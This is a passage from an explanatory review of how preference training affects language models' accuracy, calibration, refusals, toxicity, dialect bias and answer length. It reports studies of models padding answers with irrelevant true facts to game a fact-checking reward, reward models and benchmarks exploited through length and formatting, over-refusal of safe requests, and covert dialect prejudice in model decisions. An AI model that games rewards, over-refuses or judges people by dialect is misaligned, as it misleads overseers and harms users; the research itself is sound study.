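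Training without raters doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested two models trained to reason at length, mainly on mathematics and code. On six sets of factual prompts, 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. The figures were 38.3% for QwQ-32B and 51.4% for its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen 2.5. An AI judge still preferred the reasoning model's answers in 55% of comparisons for DeepSeek and 68% for Qwen.

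### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration lets users and developers tell which answers to distrust, though it doesn't make a model accurate.

OpenAI published calibration curves for GPT-4 from before and after reinforcement learning, and the later curve is clearly worse. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) interprets this as a trade-off in which the later training made GPT-4 make things up less often but worsened its calibration. That fits the inequality above, where a larger δ lowers the minimum rate of false statements. A lower minimum only makes a lower rate possible, though, and the curves don't show whether GPT-4 made things up less often after the training.

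Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, looked for the same loss in open-ended answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was correct. In more than 650 experiments, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the models trained to follow instructions were miscalibrated, and typically overconfident.

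Mistral-7B was well calibrated as a base model and fairly well calibrated after SFT, but significantly miscalibrated after preference training with DPO.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the loss each stage uses. In pretraining and SFT, a model that gives 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from them, and training should find such an easy improvement. Preference training has no similar correction. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β). Suppose a model gives one answer 60% probability and another 40%, and these figures are accurate. If the reward model scores the likelier answer one point higher whether or not it is right, that answer's probability rises to 80% when β is 1 and to more than 99.99% when β is 0.1, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

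Preference training isn't the only cause of miscalibration. Base models became underconfident, rather than overconfident, when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, so some of the miscalibration comes from the conversational format.

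Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward depends on it. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a model trained to express its confidence in words. Reinforcement learning with a reward for well-calibrated statements improved both its calibration and its accuracy compared with SFT. However, a model that is right 60% of the time can get a perfect calibration score by giving every answer 60% confidence, even though users then can't tell which answers to doubt.

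### Declining to answer

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined how often 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families declined questions they couldn't answer. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and rearranging information. The team phrased each task in 15 ways and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

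The models trained to follow instructions were right more often than the raw models. They were also wrong more often, because they avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. The models generally didn't avoid hard questions more than easy ones, as they should have if they were avoiding questions they couldn't answer correctly. Their wrong answers were also more plausible, and people checking them often missed the errors.

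Two features of the study's design weaken the case against preference training. First, Zhou and colleagues counted any response that wasn't an answer as avoidance, and the raw models' avoidance was often just unusable text. Producing less of that text hardly makes a model less honest, although readers can at least tell from gibberish that something went wrong. When the trained models did avoid a question, they were more likely to admit they didn't know. Second, Zhou and colleagues compared trained models with raw ones, not with SFT models. The BLOOM models showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on tasks with no preference training, so teaching a model to attempt whatever it is asked may be enough to stop it from declining.

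The right-hand columns of the TruthfulQA table suggest that models can still decline to answer after preference training. When told to decline unless certain, the RLHF model gave true answers 94.4% of the time, and more than a third of all its answers were true but uninformative. For the SFT model, that share was about two-thirds. But the RLHF model with pretraining text mixed in became less truthful with the same instruction, so this ability depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

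Most benchmarks give models little incentive to decline a question because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing scores higher than declining however small p is. A model that says "I don't know" when it is uncertain will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses. The researchers argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't fix this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

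### Rewarding accuracy directly

If the reward is the problem, changing it should help. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) used a reward that can make declining to answer better than guessing. A wrong answer gets −1, declining gets 0, and a correct answer gets 1/√j, where j is 1 for the most detailed correct answer and rises as the answer becomes vaguer. With the most detailed answer, guessing beats declining on average only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A vaguer correct answer with j = 4 gets only 0.5, so the model must be more than 67% likely to be right. Training on preferences built from this reward clearly raised accuracy on the questions that models chose to answer, but slightly lowered the share of all questions they answered correctly.

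For longer answers, Lin and colleagues changed both fine-tuning and DPO. They first used the model to sort instructions into those that call for facts and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual instructions, they fine-tuned it on the base model's own answers, to avoid training it to state facts it hadn't already learned. They then added DPO pairs in which the preferred answer had the larger share of verified facts. The resulting model's biographies averaged 28.5 false facts, compared with 35.0 after ordinary training, and slightly more correct ones (25.9 against 24.6). It did about as well as the ordinary DPO model on general instructions, winning 51.2% of comparisons.

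The new method undid most of the harm from ordinary DPO, but its model still produced slightly more false facts than the ordinary SFT model (28.5 versus 26.8). Training the SFT model on the accuracy pairs alone cut false facts to 23.9, but it also cut correct facts to 19.8, and the resulting model won only 40.8% of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model. Some of the loss of detail is desirable. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the model trained on both kinds of pair wrote a shorter one.

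Chen and colleagues obtained much larger gains by checking facts while the model was training. Their reward for an answer is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of factual claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a web search supports. B is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance, with λ and μ setting the weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward and averaged the results over the six sets of factual prompts.

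| Reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate against original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

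Every version raised accuracy by more than 20 points. The model trained for accuracy and detail looked best on facts alone but had the lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with true but mostly irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model that knew almost nothing about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes filled its answer with correct facts about immigration law. A fact-checker can't penalise this padding because the statements are true, but a judge choosing the better answer can. The version that combined accuracy and relevance halved the number of unsupported claims, gave more supported ones and still won most comparisons.

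The training method mattered as well as the reward. When Chen and colleagues used DPO on pairs chosen for accuracy, they reached almost the same share of supported claims (67.8%), but the win rate fell to 37.8%. They think their reinforcement-learning method helped to avoid this because it lets the model learn from fresh answers throughout training.

These gains may be somewhat inflated because the final evaluation used the same fact-checking method as the reward, though with different models. The team did no human checking, which by one estimate costs about $4 per answer. To use the automatic checker in training, they had to cut its time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

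## Do they become less toxic and less biased?

Preference-trained models usually write less openly offensive text, and they describe racial groups more favourably when a prompt names the group. There is much less evidence that they treat people more equally. Training them to avoid harm also makes them sometimes refuse harmless requests.

### Measuring toxicity

A common test uses RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings, some of them offensive. The model continues each one, and an automatic classifier called Perspective API scores the continuation for toxicity. Human raters can also judge the same text.

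Classifiers are inexpensive, but they react to surface wording. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) cites evidence that toxicity detectors flag African American English more often than standard English with the same meaning. People can take context into account, but *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found the same bias in human labels. A model can also score well with both classifiers and people by writing almost nothing.

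Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Much of the improvement may therefore just be better instruction following.

The SFT model was the least toxic. Raters also liked its continuations least and thought they fitted the prompts worst, so its low toxicity may only reflect very short or broken text. Still, the results give no sign that preference training reduced toxicity further than supervised fine-tuning had. SFT also produced the whole gain in the safety scores that Ivison and colleagues reported.

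Ouyang and colleagues also ran two bias tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which use pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, the gender of a pronoun. If the model gives one sentence a share p of the pair's total probability, its score is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A model that gives both sentences equal probability (p = 0.5) scores 1 bit, while one that favors either sentence by 90% to 10% scores 0.47. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 by this measure, and it became more biased when told to be respectful. But a model can get a low score by favoring either sentence, including the one that goes against the stereotype. The team saw no clear pattern in which sentences the model favored and thought it had become more certain in general, so the test may partly have measured overconfidence.

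### Helpful and harmless

OpenAI's team had trained mainly for helpfulness. Anthropic trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one set of conversations, crowd workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two replies. In a second set, they tried to provoke the model into using abusive language or helping with a crime such as a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers then treated the less harmful reply as the preferred one in training.

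Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, because an assistant could avoid harm by refusing every request or be helpful, in a narrow sense, by obeying every one. Reward models trained only on choices about one aim did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. Training on both sets of choices worked better, especially in larger models. Crowd workers could provoke assistants trained only for helpfulness far more easily than those trained on both sets, which were still very helpful and much less harmful. This is better evidence for preference training than InstructGPT's toxicity scores, although harm was judged by crowd workers like those who had supplied the training data.

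The effect on bias was weaker. RLHF made the models write more positively about every racial and religious group in the test, but they still wrote more positively about some groups than others.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied this conflict by training 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data. The models trained only on harmlessness ranked refusals higher almost regardless of the request. They ranked a refusal above an answer in 98.7% of cases where the assistant should refuse, but ranked the proper answer first for only 5.8% of safe requests that sounded dangerous.

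The way Anthropic collected the data may have contributed to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters chose the worse of two replies, so a model could learn what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a delicate question looks like. Bai and colleagues suspected that this caused problems in training. Tanwar and Atanasova found that nearly half of the neurons most associated with helpfulness were also among those most associated with harmlessness. Copying these neurons' activity from the helpful model into the mixed model pushed it in one direction, and copying it from the harmless model pushed it in the other. Their models were tiny by current standards, though, and Bai and colleagues found that the conflict eased as models got larger.

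### Unnecessary refusals

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine computing question that a model may refuse because it resembles a request to kill an animal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such errors to the harmful requests used in safety training. These requests contain innocent phrasing alongside the explicitly harmful words, and the model learns to associate both with refusal. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it refuses are closer to this innocent phrasing than the harmless requests it accepts.

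Researchers measure over-refusal by sending models safe requests that sound dangerous, from test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a version in which another model sorts the replies into answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. Both kinds of refusal count against the tested model.

Recent refusal rates vary widely with the model and the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that five older open models, when asked to rate how offensive a text was, refused between 40% and 74% of the time if the prompt didn't insist on an answer. That is too often for them to be much use to a content moderator. But *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated. Newer models seem to have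 largely stopped making the python mistake, at least on well-known examples.

Some refusals are right even when users dislike them, so a low refusal rate isn't good in itself. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on biology research prompts and argues that ranking models by refusal rate alone is misleading. It therefore adds 15 requests that a well-behaved model should almost always refuse.

Models can also refuse some users more often than others. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models the same writing tasks with different descriptions of the user. Refusals rose when the user claimed to be Black, but fell almost to zero when the request instead used features of African American English.

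### The same message in two dialects

Raters can easily spot an offensive remark, but unequal treatment is harder to spot because they normally compare two answers to the same prompt, and it shows only when answers to different prompts are compared. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made that comparison.

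They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge the character of speakers from recordings in different dialects. The written version used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and its translation "I am so happy when I wake up". The team put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompt never mentioned race. For an adjective x, the score is

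q(x) = average of log[ P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English) ]

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with the African American English speaker. Because the two texts in each pair have the same meaning, the difference must come from the dialect. The team got similar results with unpaired tweets, which are more realistic but differ in content. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general dislike of nonstandard writing couldn't fully explain the results.

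For comparison, the researchers named the race openly in other prompts. They compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. Favourability is the average rating of the five most strongly associated adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Stereotype strength is the average q for adjectives that Americans applied to Black people in a 1933 study, minus the average for the other adjectives.

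| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, race named | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.146 | −1.029 |
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |

(*Nature* prints the first figure without its minus sign. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), has −0.221, which fits the reported test statistic.)

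When the prompt named the race, GPT-3's top adjectives included "aggressive" and "lazy", and GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "imaginative". When only the dialect differed, GPT-3's included "dirty" and "stupid", and GPT-3.5's included "lazy" and "suspicious". The changes were statistically significant for the open stereotypes but not for the covert ones.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widened the gap between open and covert stereotypes. It did so by improving the open ones, and the data don't show that it made the covert ones worse. The comparison uses only nine prompts, so it can't rule out a modest change in the covert stereotypes in either direction. GPT-3 is also a base model, so supervised fine-tuning may have produced part of the improvement in the open ones.

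The team then asked 12 models, most of them without human-feedback training, to make decisions about the speakers. The models associated African American English less with jobs overall. They associated it least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

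GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both showed the gap in convictions and death sentences, so human feedback hadn't eliminated it. But the study didn't compare these decisions before and after feedback, and can't show whether the training made them more or less fair. The trials are best read as a sensitive test for prejudice. Their percentages don't forecast real verdicts, since no court would decide a case from an unrelated tweet.

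Feedback may fail to remove the prejudice because, as Hofmann and colleagues note, common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The reward itself may also be biased. Mire and colleagues translated test conversations into African American English by rule and found that 17 reward models then agreed with human preferences 4 points less often on average. All 17 also gave higher scores to the standard English versions. But on pairs written by people, nine favored the African American English version, six favored the standard one and two showed no clear preference, so some of the apparent prejudice was probably a reaction to awkward machine translation.

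### Newer models

Several studies have found dialect prejudice in later models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate the same paired tweets on 12 traits. All three generally rated the standard English versions more favourably, with moderate differences for "articulation" and almost none for "determination". The differences grew when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. Naming the dialect often made the bias worse. This seems to contradict the *Nature* study, but Hofmann and colleagues had named a race, not a dialect.

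Abdullah and Orji found a smaller effect in ten open models that judged people as tenants, neighbours or roommates. African American English made negative adjectives about 17% more probable. This effect is small (d = 0.18) and only modestly larger than the effect of trivial details such as whether the person likes red or blue. The study pooled base and tuned models, so its result can't isolate the effect of preference training.

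The prejudice extends beyond American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that GPT-5 Mini associated dialect with "uneducated" almost perfectly, and that this association carried over into its decisions about people. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a bias score of 0.87 and GPT-5.1 a score of 0.80, out of a maximum of 1. That test measured whether models linked Straattaal, a Dutch urban youth dialect, with names common among people with a migration background. A high score could therefore reflect information about who tends to speak the dialect rather than prejudice against them.

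The best evidence that assistants have become less biased comes from hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, each on more than 24,000 matched pairs of job applications. An OpenAI model from 2023 favored white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favored Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3 points. However, such audits usually signal race through the applicant's name, and models may handle that familiar signal much better than they handle dialect.

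Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found such a difference in *Aligned but Blind*, which compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version after all its later training. When asked directly whether "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, the base model agreed 49.6% of the time and the trained model 8.1%. When asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the base model made the stereotyped choice 64.1% of the time and the trained model 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colours, the trained model made the stereotyped choice only 38.5% of the time.

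The team argue that the trained model doesn't represent "black" as a possible reference to race, so its safeguards aren't triggered. In a smaller Llama model, strengthening the racial meaning in the internal representation of the word reduced the bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. But if the model treats "black" as a colour, the 91.4% may reflect associations with darkness more than prejudice against people. The result for names is more reassuring for anyone using the model to screen applicants.

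Prompting can also reduce bias, but not reliably. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Claude Haiku assigned speakers of both dialects the job of software engineer when told to reason step by step. The same technique increased bias in Llama 3.2.

### Who benefits from cleaner text

Making a chatbot's output less offensive improves more than its appearance. If a chatbot insults someone or repeats a slur, the words themselves do the harm, so removing them improves the answer for its reader. Raters are also well placed to judge this, because they can see the offensive words in the answer.

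The people most exposed to covert bias, such as job applicants and prospective tenants, often don't see the text in which a model assesses them. Polite wording doesn't help them if the model ranks them lower, and it could make the bias harder to catch. Hofmann and colleagues warn that developers, who commonly test only for open racism, may take its decline as a sign that they have solved the problem.

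Even the benefit to readers may be uneven. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, the requests in African American English that were almost never refused also drew more negative content, especially about politics and religion. The researchers wrote those requests themselves, in rather heavy slang, and asked for one-sentence replies, so ordinary users may see a smaller difference.

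## How much of the gain is longer answers, formatting and tone?

Much of the gain in approval comes from longer answers. In a blind test with 530 people, preference training made a model more popular, but adjusting for length removed about two-fifths of its advantage in ratings and about two-thirds of its advantage in the odds of coming first. Formatting and a friendly tone also win votes. But longer answers often contain more of what people want, so the adjusted figures can understate how much a model has improved.

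### How length gets into the reward

Raters favor longer answers only slightly, but reward models can turn this into a strong preference. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced how this happens on three datasets. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies that no person compared. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, with instructions to make one unhelpful.

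For each dataset, the team trained a reward model and then ran PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Accuracy of the reward model (%) | 61.5 | 70 | 80 |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
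| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length (%) | 2.0 | 53.4 | 27.2 |

The WebGPT dataset had the weakest preference for long answers, but the reward model trained on it had scores most strongly tied to length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair, defined as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. For most pairs, this difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. In most of the pairs it did learn with confidence, the longer answer was the preferred one. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. Length is easy to learn from noisy data, and a reward model may rely on it when it fails to learn why people chose an answer.

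The last row of the table comes from sorting answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each bucket:

share not due to length = [ Σ (n_b / N) · ΔR_b ] / ΔR

Here n_b is the number of answers in bucket b, N is the total number of answers, ΔR_b is the gain in reward within the bucket, and ΔR is the overall gain. If PPO had made answers better without changing their length, the share would be 100%. On WebGPT it was 2%, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers.

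That figure is unreliable because PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few stayed in the same length bucket. The team repeated the run with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept answers to about 120 tokens. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15.1%, which is still small. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before PPO, so the model had little room to gain reward by writing more.

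Answers also grew longer when the team used DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model. They went from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. But a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data scored shorter answers slightly higher, probably because a brief refusal is often harmless, and PPO with that reward didn't lengthen answers.

### Rewarding length and nothing else

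Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a control, the researchers sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table shows each method's win rate against ordinary SFT answers, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

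| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same, without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. That is a poor result for those reward models, and it means a win rate of 58% doesn't prove that a model has learned what people value.

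The judges in this test were OpenAI models prompted to imitate human annotators, and they may favor length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained with the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the model has to lengthen its answers by adding description. The poor results without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD are consistent with this.

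One of the paper's examples shows how length and quality can rise together. When asked which mixture a strong magnet could separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but it added a long explanation that included a muddled claim that magnetic force between the two metals pulls them apart. A rater would be right to prefer the second answer, but a reward model could learn from that choice to favour long explanations.

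### What it costs to remove the bias

Singhal and colleagues tried to prevent the lengthening both during PPO and when training the reward model. During PPO, they raised the KL penalty, discarded answers over a length limit, deducted reward for length, or rescaled the reward to keep training steady. On WebGPT, the versions that trained successfully averaged 120 to 128 tokens, compared with 230 for ordinary PPO and 100 for the SFT model. Across the three datasets, all these versions earned less reward than ordinary PPO and won only 41% to 49% of comparisons with it. Discarding long answers and deducting reward for length often stopped the reward from rising at all, apparently because PPO had trouble finding other ways to raise it.

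Changing the reward model's data worked better, though not on every dataset. One method removed pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one for any given difference in length. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting assistant averaged 148 tokens, well below the SFT model's 203, and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. This is the clearest case of a fix for length bias that also improved the answers. But on WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

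The team also added pairs in which the rejected answer was a good reply to a different question. Such pairs push a reward model to account for relevance, and the correlation between reward and length fell on all three datasets with no loss of accuracy. On WebGPT, answers shrank from 230 to 139 tokens, and the win rate against ordinary PPO was 49%, not a significant loss. On Stack, answers stayed as long as before, but the win rate was 58%. On RLCD, answers got longer and the win rate fell to 44%.

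These models were small by current standards, and the reward models were weak. The team found that a 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate, but that result is weak evidence about the much larger ones that leading companies can afford.

### Win rates at equal length

Evaluators can also correct a model's win rate for length without changing the model. In AlpacaEval, the source of many win rates that developers report, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length can change the score. The baseline model won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to answer in as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% when told to be concise.

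Their correction predicts what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. For each model, they fit the judge's choices with

P(model beats baseline) = σ( a + φ · tanh(d / s) + b · g )

Here a is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and d is the difference in length between the two answers to an instruction. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of those differences, puts d on a common scale, and φ measures how far length sways the judge. The function tanh levels off, so a difference that is already large adds little if it grows. The number g is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and b is how much that difficulty affects the comparison. To correct the win rate, they set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average over the instructions:

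corrected win rate = 100 × average of σ( a + b · g )

Two models from the March 2024 leaderboard show the effect. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6% | 38.1% |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, trained with DPO | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

GPT-4's raw win rate corresponds to odds of 0.236 / 0.764, or 0.31, and its corrected win rate to odds of 0.62. Its shorter answers had therefore halved its odds of winning. The Snorkel model's odds fell from 0.54 to 0.43, so its longer answers had raised its odds by about a quarter. GPT-4 went from 11 points behind to 8 points ahead. (This arithmetic treats all instructions alike, whereas the real calculation averages over them.)

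The biggest falls in rank were among open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues think their developers may have exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, perhaps because they were targeting AlpacaEval. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. But Arena votes also measure approval, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that the benchmark measures quality better.

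The Olmo team's AlpacaEval 2 scores are already corrected for length, so longer answers alone probably can't explain their sharp rise under DPO. But the correction doesn't account for lists, bold text or tone, which could explain part of the rise.

Developers can also game the corrected score. If they cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where it already does well, the formula can attribute the poor results to length. This trick raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues limited φ to weaken the trick, which lowered the figure to 12.2%. Even without such tricks, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long its answers were told to be.

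### Lists, bold text and emojis

Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction, called style control, to votes by people. It estimates each model's strength β from the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, and style control adds terms for four visible features:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The features are length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For each one, z is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), which the site then normalises. Dividing by the total means that 500 tokens against 520 counts as a small difference, while 20 against 40 counts as a large one. The γ values show how strongly each feature goes with winning. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran the site, gives these estimates:

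| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. If two models are equally strong, one unit of z for length raises the expected win rate from 50% to 56%, while one unit for lists raises it by less than one percentage point. The estimated effect of lists more than triples when the formula leaves length out, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

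Formatting can still make a big difference to an individual model's rank. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th on the ordinary leaderboard to 14th when LMSYS corrected for length alone, 8th when it corrected for formatting alone, and 10th when it corrected for both. Correcting for both lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first whichever features LMSYS corrected for, so style didn't account for its lead.

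LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains that the site's operators later added emojis and emotional tone to the formula after noticing that newer models sounded more emotional. The expanded formula counts emojis and sorts answers by tone into five grades, from very negative to very positive. LMArena cautions that answers with a more positive tone may also be better, in which case the formula would wrongly attribute some of their quality to tone.

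A model trained on Arena votes may overuse headers even if voters prefer them only weakly, as Geng and colleagues' header experiment showed.

Companies have good reason to tune models for these votes. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. The operators also said they would add the publicly released version and tighten their rules.

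The site is now called Arena, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models through late October 2026, including on separate leaderboards for agents and web development. The ranking code is public, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes an example of the style-controlled leaderboard. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* reports that the site releases a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check its rankings.

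### A blind test with 530 people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same model before and after preference training, whose effect leaderboards can't isolate. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. The team used these ratings to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. One version learned from everyone's ratings together. The other also learned a separate code for each rater, which let it adapt its answers to that person.

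Two years later, 530 of the raters, from 52 countries, compared both versions with the original Llama. A fourth model was a Llama with a description of the rater in its prompt. Meta had already preference-trained the original, so the experiment shows what a further round of training on human ratings added.

Participants didn't know which model was which. Each held four sets of conversations, one each about anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. For each set, they wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models and chose their favorite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each from 0 to 100.

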